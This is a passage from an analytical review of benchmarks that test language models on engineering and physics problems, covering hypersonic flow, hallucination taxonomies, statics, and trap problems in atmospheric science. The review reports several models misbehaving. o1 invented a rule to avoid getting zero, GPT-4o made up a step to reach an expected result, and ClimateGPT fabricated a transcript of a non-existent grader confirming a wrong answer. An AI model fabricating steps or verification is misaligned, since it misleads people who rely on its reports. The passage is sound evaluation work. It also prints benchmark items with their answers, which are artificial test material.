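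The correct limit is f(K) → 2K². The M² in K² cancels the 1/M² outside, leaving Cp → 2θ², the small-angle form of 2 sin²θ. (The coefficient 2 is the Newtonian value, and for γ = 1.4 it becomes γ + 1, or 2.4.) GLM-5 or whoever transcribed the answer may have written f where Cp belonged, since the summary printed with the excerpt has Cp tending to 2 sin²θ.

The formula Cp = (1/M²) f(K) also holds at moderate hypersonic speeds, where Cp still varies with Mach number. The principle follows only if f grows like K² when K is large, so a proof has to show that it does. The excerpt states the limit without deriving it, and gets it wrong. A score of 100 means that the judge gave full marks on all eight items, including accuracy of calculation.

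Claude Opus 4.5 used the oblique-shock relations and scored 90. According to the published explanation, it left out the formal derivation for lift and got half marks on the third item, "Derivation Setup". But the third item in the published marking scheme is consistent units, and half marks there would have given 92.5.

GPT-5.2's answer was still worse than the other two, and the judge correctly identified why. But the scores suggest that the judge rewards a familiar framework and a familiar final result, and checks the steps between them less closely. This matters for the tier claim because the judge's score is the only numerical measure of these answers.

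### Gas leaving a porous wall

Some heat shields protect a vehicle by releasing gas through their surface. An ablating shield chars and gives off gas as it heats up, while a transpiring shield has coolant pushed through its pores. To calculate the flow next to either kind of wall, an engineer needs a boundary condition that links the gas leaving the wall to the gas moving away from it. The second problem asks for a derivation of this condition in a chemically reacting boundary layer, starting from a fixed control volume, an imaginary box used to track what enters and leaves.

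Take a very thin box lying on the wall, with area A. The wall supplies gas at a rate ṁ_w per unit area, so ṁ_w A enters through the bottom each second. If the gas just above the wall has density ρ_w and moves away from it at speed v_w, then ρ_w v_w A leaves through the top. The amounts that pass through the thin sides or collect inside the box shrink to nothing as the box gets thinner. What enters must therefore leave:

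ρ_w v_w = ṁ_w.

For example, a wall that releases 0.05 kg of gas per square metre per second into gas with a density of 0.1 kg/m³ pushes that gas outwards at 0.5 m/s.

The same box gives a condition for each chemical species. The flow carries species i away from the wall at a rate ρ_w v_w Y_i, where Y_i is its share of the gas by mass, and diffusion adds a flux J_i. The sum must equal the rate at which the wall supplies that species. If the wall supplies none, the outward flow must balance diffusion towards the wall. GPT-5.2 derived the overall condition in this way, then the balance for each species, and received full marks.

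Claude Opus 4.5 treated the question as one about designing a fuel injector. It wrote

ṁ_w = C_d A√(2ρΔP),

which is the standard equation for flow through a small opening, or orifice. The pressure drop across the opening is ΔP, and C_d is a correction factor found by experiment. Zheng and colleagues call this context hallucination, because the equation belongs to fluid dynamics but comes from propulsion.

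GLM-5 wrote

v_w = −(κ/μ)∇P,

which is Darcy's law for slow flow through a porous material, with permeability κ, viscosity μ and pressure gradient ∇P. It went on to discuss a soil foundation and its hydraulic conductivity. Zheng and colleagues call this domain hallucination, because the answer left aerodynamics for soil mechanics.

The equations are more relevant to the problem than these descriptions suggest. Both give the amount of fluid that a given pressure will push through an opening or a porous solid, and the boundary condition uses that amount as an input. Engineers who model porous heat shields use Darcy's law for the gas moving inside the material. GLM-5's equation could therefore have been part of a larger calculation for the same wall, although it doesn't answer the question. The answer belongs to another discipline because of its remarks about soil rather than its equation.

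Claude Opus 4.5's equation, however, has the wrong units. It gives kilograms per second for a whole opening, while ρ_w v_w is in kilograms per second per square metre. A unit check would have caught the mistake when the model put its expression into the boundary condition. Darcy's law gives a speed, as it should, and would have passed. The judge nevertheless gave the injector answer 20 points and the groundwater answer none.

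Zheng and colleagues blame the wording of the problem. "Injection" is also a fuel-system term, and "porous wall" and "mass injection" could suggest seepage through soil. This is a reasonable guess, and the two answers do look like associations with those words. But GPT-5.2 was given the same problem and was not misled. The paper also describes the benchmark's problems as framed in Chinese, so the models may have seen Chinese terms with different associations. One way to test the explanation would be to replace "injection" with "blowing", another common term for the same process, and ask each model again several times. The paper reports no such test.

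### Domain and context hallucination compared with other categories

Zheng and colleagues define hallucination as the fabrication of formulas, constants or physical laws not found in established theory. Neither answer about the porous wall fits this definition, because Darcy's law and the orifice equation are both real and appear in ordinary textbooks. By the paper's definitions, the two answers are formula errors, a category that includes choosing the wrong governing equation. In the terms used for the steel column, they are formula selection errors.

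The judge also used a separate label, "domain mismatch", which is not in the list of error types. A groundwater equation in a hypersonics problem seems to fit that label. It is unclear how a domain mismatch differs from a domain hallucination, and the judge may have chosen between them inconsistently. About 14 percent of the error labels in the paper are for hallucination, but some of these probably describe real equations used in the wrong place, so the figure does not measure how often models invented physics.

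No human checked the labels the way an expert checked the judge's marks. Sorting errors by type is difficult even for a model trained to do it. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, trained a detector on about 90,000 examples covering 11 types of hallucination. It chose the right label for 83 percent of the test answers, but it did much worse on misremembered or wrongly inferred facts, which it often labeled correct.

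The names cause another problem because "context" has other meanings in research on hallucination. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), researchers first used the word "hallucination" for machine translations that had nothing to do with the source text. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) divides hallucinations into two types by their relation to a source. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the source, as when an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and a summary says 2021. The source neither supports nor contradicts extrinsic hallucinations, some of which are true.

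A chatbot often has no source document, so later researchers adapted the scheme. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) keeps "intrinsic" for output that conflicts with the text given to the model, but redefines "extrinsic" as output that is inconsistent with the training data. A false statement is therefore not a hallucination if the training data supports it. A model whose training data ends in September 2023 may name Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics without hallucinating, even though Paris has held them since.

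*Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides hallucinations into three types. Input-conflicting output departs from what the user asked or supplied. Fact-conflicting output contradicts established knowledge or cannot be verified. Context-conflicting output contradicts the model's own earlier text. In the paper's example of this last type, a model names Adam Silver as commissioner of the National Basketball Association and a few sentences later calls him Stern, his predecessor's name.

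Applying these definitions to the two failed answers about the porous wall gives the following:

| Scheme | What "context" means | Injector answer | Groundwater answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | the part of the field a problem belongs to | context hallucination | domain hallucination |
| Bang and colleagues | the text given to the model | intrinsic | intrinsic |
| Zhang, Li and colleagues | the model's own earlier text | input-conflicting | input-conflicting |
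| Xu and colleagues | source material supplied with a task | contradicts the input | contradicts the input |

The other three schemes put both answers in one category, because both models misread the question. The distinction between a neighbouring branch and an unrelated discipline is Zheng and colleagues' own. It could be useful to engineers, who would probably notice groundwater in a heat-shield calculation sooner than they would notice an injector equation. But a reader who knows the usual terms will misunderstand "context hallucination".

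For the same reason, figures from different studies are not comparable. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, applied the three-way scheme to 800 exchanges between people and chatbots from 2023. Annotators found hallucinations in 251 of them and classed 157 as fact-conflicting, 85 as input-conflicting and 9 as context-conflicting. Those nine are contradictions within a conversation, so they don't show how common context hallucination is in the engineering sense. Cossio sees the lack of agreed categories as an obstacle to comparing hallucination rates. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that the definition a benchmark adopts determines what it measures.

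GPT-5.2's failed proof is harder to place in the three general schemes. It uses linearized theory, which is real and well represented in textbooks, and it stays on the subject of the question. But the theory requires βθ to be much less than 1, and the problem does not meet that condition. Most of these categories come from work on summaries, translations and factual questions, where a statement is usually either supported or not. An equation can be true in general and wrong for the case at hand. Of the four schemes, only Zheng and colleagues' covers this, because its formula errors include using an equation whose conditions are not met.

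### Does severity depend on the tier?

When Zheng and colleagues introduce one of their proposed repairs, they write that the case studies "demonstrate that hallucination severity is uncorrelated with model tier". As support, they say that even GPT-5.2 sometimes applies formulas from the wrong regime, while lower-tier models make up whole families of equations when the context is ambiguous. Read literally, these examples describe a relationship between severity and tier, with the best model making the smaller error and the weaker models making the larger one.

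The evidence is also very thin. Zheng and colleagues chose the two problems as illustrations from a test of 420, and for each they show one answer per model. Three of these six answers are serious failures. One is GPT-5.2's proof, which they classify as a wrong regime rather than a hallucination, so the comparison includes no hallucination from the frontier tier. The other two come from GLM-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which ranked third and fifth of the 12 models. Both are in the strong tier, although the paper elsewhere counts GLM-5 as a frontier model. The comparison omits the low-tier models, which would test the claim best.

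A correlation also needs a measure of severity, and the paper's only one is the judge's score. The judge gave the same 20 points to a theory for the wrong speed range and to an equation from another branch of engineering. The score also covers presentation, units and interpretation, so it does not measure how far an answer is from the right physics. Zheng and colleagues report no correlation coefficient, but across the three failures, the correlation between a model's composite score on the whole test and the judge's score for the failed answer works out at about 0.3. With three points, even a correlation of 0.99 would not be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. These data are not enough to determine whether severity is related to tier.

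The order might even reverse if severity means the chance that an error reaches a design unnoticed. An engineer would see at once that a discussion of soil foundations does not belong in a heat-shield calculation. The injector equation is easier to miss, and linearized supersonic theory, which aerodynamicists learn as students, is easier still. By this measure, GPT-5.2's error may be the worst of the three.

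The two problems do support the more modest conclusion that a high overall score does not rule out a complete failure on a particular problem. GLM-5 averaged almost 80 across the test but scored 0 on the porous wall. GPT-5.2 had the best average but scored 20 on a proof for which two lower-ranked models got at least 90. The three models rank in exactly the opposite order on the two problems, so an engineer cannot infer from a good answer to one question that the same model will choose suitable physics for the next.

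The paper's numerical results offer a broader, though indirect, test of severity. They show how many of each model's numbers were off by 10 to 50 percent and how many by 50 percent or more. Leaving out missing answers, and counting only numbers that were off by at least 10 percent, the share that were off by 50 percent or more is:

| Tier | Models | Share of wrong numbers off by 50% or more | Range across models |
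|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 2 | 41% | 30–49% |
| Strong | 7 | 57% | 39–64% |
| Low | 3 | 81% | 68–90% |

On this measure, weaker models make larger errors as well as more of them. This result, from all 12 ranked models, is some evidence against the claim that severity in general is unrelated to tier. It does not show whether the severity of hallucinations varies with tier, because the figures also include arithmetic slips and misread data. A misplaced decimal point can produce a huge error even when the physics is right. The models also failed on different problems. A strong model's few errors probably come from harder questions, where a wrong method might miss by more or less than on an easy one. A fairer comparison would use problems that both strong and weak models got wrong and measure how far each answer was from the correct physics.

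## Errors in fluid mechanics, heat transfer, statics and theoretical physics problems

Models also make mistakes in fluid mechanics, heat transfer and statics, including some that a unit check would miss. These subjects are standard in mechanical engineering degrees and their formulas appear in many textbooks, so limited training data is a less likely explanation for these errors than for those in hypersonic heating, a specialist subject.

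### A pressure at an open exit

*DO VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (Wasiq, Tawseeq and colleagues, 2026) tested models on engineering problems with diagrams. In one problem, the task was to find the force needed to hold a plug in place at the end of a pipe while fluid flows out around it into the air. A model used Bernoulli's equation to calculate an exit pressure of about 364 kPa.

For steady flow without friction, Bernoulli's equation relates the pressure p and speed V at two points at the same height:

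p₁ + ½ρV₁² = p₂ + ½ρV₂²,

where ρ is the density. Given any three of the pressures and speeds, it returns the fourth, so it will produce an exit pressure if someone solves for one. But the surroundings already fix that pressure. Outside the pipe there is no wall to hold the jet in, and any excess pressure would push the fluid outwards until the difference disappeared. A jet slower than sound therefore leaves at atmospheric pressure, which is zero on the gauge scale that engineers use. The correct method is to set p₂ to zero and, if necessary, use Bernoulli's equation to find the pressure upstream.

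The mistake carries over into the force on the plug. A momentum balance gives

F = p₁A₁ − p₂A₂ − ρQ(V₂ − V₁),

where A₁ and A₂ are the areas of the pipe and the exit, and Q is the volume of fluid passing per second. The term p₂A₂ should be zero. With 364 kPa acting on an exit of 10 cm², it becomes a force of 364 N that does not exist. All the units are right, and Bernoulli's equation belongs to the subject. The model overlooked a condition that the equation does not contain, namely that the exit is open to the air.

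### Air properties at the wrong temperature

In another problem from the same study, a stream of air at 25°C cools a computer chip. To find how fast the chip loses heat, an engineer first calculates the Reynolds number Re = VL/ν, where V is the air's speed, L is a length and ν is the air's viscosity divided by its density. A formula fitted to experiments then gives the Nusselt number Nu, and the heat transfer coefficient is h = Nu·k/L, where k is the air's thermal conductivity.

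Both ν and k depend on temperature, and the air temperature falls from that of the chip at its surface to that of the stream further out. Many of these formulas therefore require properties at the film temperature, the average of the two, which was about 308 K here. The model used properties at the stream temperature, about 300 K.

Wasiq and colleagues say that using air properties at 300 K instead of 308 K led to an incorrect heat transfer coefficient, h, but the effect must have been small. According to standard tables, going from 300 K to 308 K raises air's kinematic viscosity, ν, by about 5 percent and its thermal conductivity, k, by about 2 percent. In laminar flow over a flat plate, h varies as k/√ν, so the two changes nearly cancel and the error is about 0.2 percent. In turbulent flow it is nearer 2 percent. Both errors are within the study's 5 percent tolerance for final answers.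 For a surface at 150°C in turbulent flow, the same shortcut would overstate h by about 10 percent.

Two other examples involve larger mistakes. In one, a model assumed that a gas was compressed at constant pressure throughout, although the diagram showed stops that would halt the piston partway. In the other, it left out part of a satellite's rotation and underestimated its angular momentum by about 45 percent.

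### How common these errors were

The full test has 696 problems: 236 in thermodynamics, 171 in dynamics, 100 in mechanics of materials, 96 in heat and mass transfer, and 93 in fluid mechanics. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B worked through them in eight labelled stages, such as stating assumptions, choosing equations and doing the algebra. A model judge marked each stage out of 10. The scoring then reduced the mark if earlier stages were weak, so flawless algebra on a bad equation did not earn full credit.

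Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 2.87 out of 10 and Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 1.67, but these scores depend heavily on how the answers were marked. When the same judge marked all eight stages in one pass, without the extra deductions, the averages were 8.00 and 5.75. Nine students reviewed some of the marks, and Wasiq and colleagues report a correlation of 0.975 between the students' marks and the judge's. However, the students saw the judge's mark and could move it by at most two points, so a high correlation was almost inevitable.

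In the marks for individual stages, before any reduction for earlier mistakes, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 8.14 for choosing equations and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 4.40, the widest gap at any stage. Gemini's weakest stage was algebra, at 4.34. The stronger model usually found a suitable equation and then miscalculated, while the weaker one often chose the wrong equation. Because the comparison covers only two models, it is only weak evidence of how errors vary with capability.

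The study's counts of error types come from a pilot with an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash:

| Subject | Arithmetic errors | Other frequent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid mechanics | 49 | wrong formula (31), boundary conditions (31) |
| Heat and mass transfer | 45 | wrong or unjustified assumptions (31) |
| Mechanics of materials | 80 | misused stress formulas (44), misread geometry (36) |

The paper does not give totals, so these counts can't be turned into shares. In fluid mechanics, formula errors and arithmetic errors tended to occur together, with a correlation of 0.75. Wasiq and colleagues take this to mean that wrong equations lead to wrong numbers. If so, some of the errors counted as arithmetic began with the formula. Misread diagrams accounted for 56 percent of errors in hydrostatic pressure problems and 59 percent in problems on internal forces and equilibrium.

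### Statics with and without diagrams

Statics, the study of forces on objects at rest, needs few formulas. A typical problem has a beam 6 metres long, supported at both ends, with a load that rises steadily from zero at the left end to 12 kN per metre at the right. The total load is the area of the load triangle, ½ × 6 × 12 = 36 kN, and it acts two thirds of the way along, 4 metres from the left. Balancing moments about the left end gives 36 × 4 / 6 = 24 kN at the right support, which leaves 12 kN at the left. Someone who put the load at the middle of the beam would wrongly get 18 kN at each end, which also adds up to 36 kN.

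This problem is from Culleton and Chang (2026), in *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability*. They asked ChatGPT to write statics problems until it began to repeat itself, and kept 25. They then redrew each problem as a diagram, and finally changed the numbers in the diagrams. These are the numbers of correct answers:

| Type of question | Total | ChatGPT-5, text | ChatGPT-5, diagram | ChatGPT-5, diagram with new values | Gemini, text |
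|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Direct calculation | 7 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| Several steps | 10 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| All | 25 | 25 (100%) | 17 (68%) | 15 (60%) | 15 (60%) |

ChatGPT's perfect score on the text version means little because ChatGPT wrote the questions. Gemini's score is a better measure of their difficulty, although the paper does not specify the Gemini model.

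Few of the errors seem to have been conceptual. Culleton and Chang write that both models consistently followed suitable procedures but often got the final number wrong. They do not explain why ChatGPT missed the two conceptual questions after the values changed. In earlier trials with three-dimensional textbook problems, ChatGPT made a more basic mistake, assigning the components of a force to the wrong axes.

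Culleton and Chang attribute the lower scores with diagrams more to difficulty with multi-step reasoning than to poor image recognition, but their results don't separate the two causes. The text and diagram versions of a problem need the same steps, and ChatGPT completed all of them when given the text. It also did better on multi-step questions after the values changed, while its score on direct calculations fell. With only seven to ten questions of each type, a difference of two questions may be due to chance.

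For historical context, they also cite a 2024 result in which GPT-4 averaged 82 percent on a university statics exam, compared with a class average of 75 percent. Despite that score, it struggled to tell which truss members were in tension and which were in compression. GPT-4 is now several generations old.

### Two invented rules

The errors so far all involve real equations. Clear cases of fabrication are harder to find, but *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao and colleagues, 2025) contains two, both from now-old models.

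The first is a line of algebra by GPT-4o, which needed the imaginary part of a quantity k:

k = √(ωσ) ≈ √(ωσ) (1/√2 + i/√2).

Here i is the square root of −1. In problems of this kind, ω is the frequency of an electromagnetic wave and σ is the conductivity of the material it enters. The two sides cannot be equal, because the left is a positive real number and the right is complex. If ωσ is 4, for example, the line equates 2 with about 1.41 + 1.41i.

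The right-hand side is the textbook answer for a good conductor, where k² is close to iωσ. Since the square root of i is (1 + i)/√2, the square root of iωσ is the expression GPT-4o wrote. Its imaginary part describes how quickly the wave dies away inside the metal. GPT-4o had dropped the i under the root and had to restore it to get this answer. Chung and colleagues print another line in which GPT-4o turns iω(σ − iω) into ω(σ + iω). When σ is large, that changes iωσ into ωσ, which would explain the missing i, although they do not say that both lines come from the same solution.

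The second rule is o1's. In a particle physics calculation, o1 had to find the trace of a product of matrices, meaning the sum of the entries on the diagonal. The product ended in

(1 + γ₅)(1 − γ₅).

The matrix γ₅ squares to 1, so these two factors multiply to 1 − γ₅² = 0, and the whole trace is zero. o1 reached this result but then wrote that the trace should be expanded without combining the factors, to keep the trace from vanishing.

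The rule that o1 used to avoid getting zero does not exist. The product (1 + γ₅)(1 − γ₅) expands to 1 − γ₅ + γ₅ − γ₅², which is zero because γ₅² = 1. A diagonal matrix with entries 1 and −1 gives the same result. Adding it to the identity matrix gives a diagonal of 2 and 0, subtracting it from the identity gives 0 and 2, and the product of these two matrices is zero. The zero was a sign that o1 had set up the expression incorrectly. o1 reached the correct result in only one of several attempts, and Chung and colleagues conclude that it invented the rule to reach an answer it had guessed or remembered.

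In both cases the model seems to have started with the expected result and made up a step to reach it. Chung and colleagues do not report how often this happened. They describe a related error in which models reproduced a published result without adapting it to the problem. In one problem, the strength of an interaction had an extra factor of 1/√2, which the model's answer omitted. The relevant contribution depends on the square of that strength, so the omission would make it twice as large as it should be.

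The benchmark had 57 problems, 11 of them at research level. Averaged over five attempts, o1 solved 18 percent of those 11, o3-mini 15 percent and GPT-4o none. Models have improved a lot since then. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer to 49 of 50 unpublished research-level problems in theoretical physics, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. It could search the literature and write programs, whereas the 2025 scores came from models without such tools, so the model accounts for only part of the difference.

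Like the 2025 scores, the figure of 49 is based on final answers, so a solution with an invented step would pass if its answer was correct. Invented steps are less likely to explain many of these successes, because the answers were unpublished and the model could not have worked toward a remembered result.

### Does performance follow model size?

In general, larger models do better on engineering problems. *EngiBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 models on problems at three levels of difficulty. Most models got 70 to 90 percent of the one-step problems right. On problems with several steps, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed above 80 percent, while a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model got about 52 percent and several other small models fell below 40 percent. On open-ended design tasks, the best models scored close to 7 and the small ones under 4, while human experts averaged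 8.74.

Llama 4 was an exception, doing well on the structured problems but poorly on the open-ended ones. In one case it scored zero for weighing competing goals because it left out the trade-offs. The sizes of the commercial models are not public, so the comparison is partly between leading commercial models and small open ones.

Zhou and colleagues also rewrote the problems to include the formulas, constants and definitions needed to solve them. On the multi-step problems, this raised the accuracy of the small Qwen2.5-7B by 16.6 percent and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash by only 2.4 percent. Missing formulas therefore lower the scores of small models much more. Similarly, the formula sheet in the heat-shield test helped the weaker of the two models more.

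The pattern does not hold when the task is to find someone else's mistake. In *PHYSDOX* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), models read plans for measuring signals from the body, such as heartbeat or muscle activity, and label each one valid, slightly flawed or fatally flawed. One kind of fatal flaw is to record a muscle signal with components up to 500 Hz at only 500 samples per second. Sampling theory requires more than twice the highest frequency, or over 1,000 samples per second here. At 500 samples per second, no later processing could tell a 400 Hz component from one at 100 Hz.

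In the main test, 377 of the 683 plans are fatally flawed. For the table, each model answered three times and its most common label counted. Macro-F1 is a score out of 100 that weights the three labels equally and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

| Model | Macro-F1 | Fatal flaws caught |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 53.0 | 79.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.4 | 67.6% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 46.3 | 43.2% |
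| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 45.5 | 62.6% |
| MiMo v2.5 Pro | 44.7 | 36.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5 | 83.8% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash beat the larger V4 Pro on both measures. GPT-5.5 came first on one measure because it caught the most fatal flaws, but last on the other because it was poor at telling the three labels apart. Whether capability helps therefore depends on what is scored. GPT-5.5 would be the best of the six models for an engineer who mainly wants to stop impossible plans from going ahead.

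Liu and colleagues attribute the misses to scaffold bias, in which a model treats a complete, professional-looking procedure as evidence that the physics works. Models approved one plan in which a metal plate stands between a radar and the person whose heartbeat the radar is meant to detect. The rest of the plan, including its filters, reference sensors and statistics, is conventional. Models missed more of the flaws that require combining several facts from a plan than of those visible in a single detail, which fits this explanation.

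### Can people spot the errors?

Liu and colleagues gave the same plans to people. Two experts caught 96.5 percent of the fatal flaws, graduate students with technical training 93.8 percent, and people without specialist training 50.9 percent. The models averaged 58.4 percent across all settings. The untrained readers did well when the flaw was easy to picture, such as a sensor on the wrong part of the body (92.1 percent). They caught only 17.9 percent of the sampling errors, since someone who doesn't know the rule has no reason to suspect a rate of 500 samples per second.

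In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) tested students on answers that a model had produced. They first gave GPT-5.1 screenshots of multiple-choice questions from two standard tests of basic physics, asking each question 100 times. The model was right 76 percent of the time in mechanics and 57 percent in electricity and magnetism. On some questions it chose the same wrong option almost every time, so asking again would not have exposed the mistake.

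Thirty-eight engineering students then judged four of GPT-5.1's answers, two right and two wrong, each with a short explanation. The students accepted a wrong answer in 6 of 76 judgements (7.9 percent) and rejected a right one in 16 of 76 (21.1 percent). They were therefore better at rejecting wrong answers than at accepting right ones, although one sentence in the paper's results states the reverse.

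The more often students used AI, the less accurately they judged the answers (correlation −0.36). Deutsch and Oca present this as worse detection of hallucinations. But their measure counts all four judgements, and 16 of the 22 mistakes were rejections of correct answers. Frequent users may have been too suspicious rather than too trusting, and the published correlation is not enough to tell which.

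The students' confidence was little guide to whether they were right, since most reported high confidence either way, including several who accepted a wrong answer. How an answer is presented may also matter. Deutsch and Oca cite a study of programming questions by Kabir and colleagues, in which people missed the errors in nearly 40 percent of cases and often preferred ChatGPT's answers for their clarity and professional tone.

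People probably accept wrong answers more often in everyday use than the students did in the survey. The students had taken courses covering the basic ideas in the questions, and the survey asked them directly whether each solution was correct. An engineer who asks a chatbot for an unfamiliar formula has neither that background nor a prompt to check the answer.

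## Altered environmental-science problems and how the error varies with capability

A wrong answer from a weak model is hard to interpret, because the model may have used a formula outside its valid range or may not know the subject. Ran, Ma and colleagues tried to separate these causes in AtmosCoder-Bench, a test released in August 2026, by including pairs of problems that differ in one condition. A model that solves the original problem but fails the altered one knows the basic method and has probably missed the change. Results on these pairs are the main evidence that formula selection errors become rarer as models improve.

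### Answers in the form of programs

AtmosCoder-Bench has 436 problems from 13 textbooks on weather, climate, air pollution and related subjects. For each problem, the model writes a short Python function that takes the given values as inputs and returns the answers with their units. Ran, Ma and colleagues run the function and compare each number with a reference answer, allowing an error of 5 percent. A problem counts as solved only if every requested quantity is right. If the program crashes, the model gets the error message and can try again, up to five attempts in total, but it can't retry after returning a wrong number.

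Because the computer does the arithmetic, a wrong number usually points to the method, which the program shows. One problem asks about winds at 80° north on a spherical Earth. DeepSeek V4 Flash listed the latitude and the Earth's radius among its inputs but marked them "not needed" and used the formulas for a flat surface. It returned zero for the divergence, the rate at which the air spreads out, instead of −17.8 units. In another problem, GPT-5.5 correctly labelled a heat flux as the average over a layer of air, then put it into a formula that needs the flux at the ground.

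The number a model reports in a written solution may not come from the equation it has just stated. Six configurations (each a model with thinking on or off) calculated the flow of water vapour near a cloud droplet. Four of them dropped the minus sign, which gives the direction of the flow, in every written answer. Across all six, the sign was present in 6 of 18 written answers and 14 of 18 programs.

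Models occasionally invent the calculation itself. In one answer, ClimateGPT-70B, a model adapted for climate questions, invented a transcript in which a non-existent grading program confirmed a result of 1.5 million. The model's own function returned the correct value, 0.000005. Ran, Ma and colleagues confirmed ten responses of this kind, all from ClimateGPT models and Qwen 3.6 27B. They searched for telltale phrases, so they may have missed others.

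Multiple-choice tests also hide errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the right option on 96.5 percent of 480 problems from an earlier atmospheric science test, but it computed the right answer on only 78.3 percent when it could not see the options. In some cases, models calculated a value that was far off, noted that it was not on the list, and chose the nearest option.

Writing a program does little to improve a model's physics. With thinking on, GPT-5.5 solved 97.6 percent of the 436 problems when it wrote programs and 95.6 percent when it answered in prose. For each of the other general-purpose models tested both ways, the two scores also differed by 3 points or less.

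### From a parent problem to a trap

A trap is made by changing one condition in a textbook problem, called the parent, so that the original solution method no longer works. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) had already applied this idea to 279 difficult mathematics problems. Every model did worse on the versions that needed a new method, and many errors came from using a memorised technique without checking that it still worked.

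The wind around a centre of low or high pressure is one example. When air moves in a straight line without friction, the pressure force balances the Coriolis force, the apparent sideways push from the Earth's rotation. The speed at which they balance is the geostrophic wind, G. For air to move at speed M around a circle of radius R, there must be a net inward force of M²/R per kilogram.

In the parent problem, the air circles a low. The pressure force fG points inwards and the Coriolis force fM points outwards, where f depends on latitude, so

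fG − fM = M²/R.

With G = 10 m/s, f = 0.0001 per second and R = 500 km, the wind speed is 8.54 m/s. The trap replaces the low with a high and leaves the numbers alone. Both forces now point the other way:

fM − fG = M²/R.

The correct speed is 13.82 m/s, the smaller of the two solutions. A model that keeps the parent problem's method reports 8.54 m/s, which is 38 percent too low. Nine configurations attempted each trap three times, and 9 of the 27 runs on this one returned 8.54 m/s.

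Another trap depends on a boundary that the text does not mention. Two balls, each 4 cm across, sit on a frictionless surface with their centres 8 cm apart. Someone launches them straight at each other, so slowly that the Earth's rotation bends their paths, and the task is to find the speed at which they just miss. The usual method treats the deflection as small and assumes that the balls pass at the halfway point. For balls of diameter d whose centres start a distance S apart, it gives

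v = fS²/(4d).

Balls that start this close together would touch before they reached halfway. Working out the full curved path gives

v = f(S² − d²)/(4d).

The usual formula is therefore too high by a factor of S²/(S² − d²). The error is 33 percent here, but only 0.01 percent for balls that start a hundred diameters apart. Eighteen of the 27 runs, from seven of the nine configurations, returned the usual formula's value, and only five runs were correct.

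Ran, Ma and colleagues call this a regime-boundary trap. On average, the configurations solved 42 percent of these traps, compared with 63 to 87 percent for the other five types, which include overlooked geometry, reversed directions and confused definitions. But at most 11 of the 67 traps can be regime-boundary traps, since the average across the whole set was about 80 percent.

Each trap had to pass several checks:

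- It has exactly one defensible answer.
- The parent's method gives an answer 13 to 880 percent away from the correct one (median 65 percent), so the 5 percent tolerance cannot hide the mistake.
- It is fair, meaning that the text contains everything needed and a frontier model, reasoning carefully, has found the correct answer.

A person then reviewed the physics. For each trap, Ran, Ma and colleagues also stored a program that applies the wrong method, so they can recognise that method's exact result in a model's answer.

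### The Trap Gap

To allow for differences in basic ability, the main measure counts only traps whose parent the model solved in the same run:

Trap Gap = traps failed / traps whose parent the model solved.

A model that solves 60 parents and fails 6 of the matching traps has a Trap Gap of 10 percent. These are the averages over three runs, all in percent:

| Model | Thinking | Parents solved | Traps solved | Trap Gap | Failure on a repeat |
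|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | on | 98.0 | 96.0 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | on | 97.0 | 96.5 | 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | on | 90.5 | 87.1 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | off | 90.5 | 88.6 | 7 | 3 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | on | 88.1 | 82.1 | 11 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | off | 81.6 | 72.6 | 21 | 9 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | off | 83.1 | 73.1 | 21 | 9 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | on | 85.1 | 64.7 | 29 | 8 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | off | 66.7 | 57.2 | 36 | 19 |

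The Trap Gap was 36 percent for the weakest configuration and 3 percent for the two strongest. Turning thinking on reduced the gap for all four models tested with it both on and off, by 15 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 10 for Qwen 3.6 27B, 7 for Qwen 3.5 9B and 4 for GPT-5.5. Qwen 3.6 27B also had a smaller gap than Qwen 3.5 9B, by 15 points with thinking off and 18 with it on. These two models come from different releases, so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

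Ran, Ma and colleagues also gave 346 of the 436 problems new values while keeping the original method valid. No configuration did significantly worse on the new versions, so unfamiliar numbers do not explain the gaps.

Inconsistency explains some of the difference. A weak model may solve a parent in one run and fail it in the next, so it would fail some traps even if the changed condition made no difference. The last column of the table estimates this effect as the chance that a model fails one of the 436 unaltered problems in one run, given that it solved the same problem in another. The estimate uses two published counts for each model, the problems it solved at least once and the problems it solved in all three runs.

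For Qwen 3.5 9B with thinking off, inconsistency could account for about half of the 36 percent. Subtracting the last column from the Trap Gap leaves 17 to 21 points for the 9B model, 7 to 12 for the 27B model and 1 to 4 for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The error still becomes rarer with capability, but less steeply. Thinking no longer appears to help the 9B model, which has 21 points left with thinking on and 17 with it off, though with only 67 traps, a four-point difference could easily be chance.

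The Trap Gap also includes every failure, whatever its cause. Across the five traps with full published counts, 75 runs failed, and 48 of them returned exactly the value the parent's method gives. Some of the other 27 may have failed because the altered problem needed harder mathematics.

### Who wrote the traps

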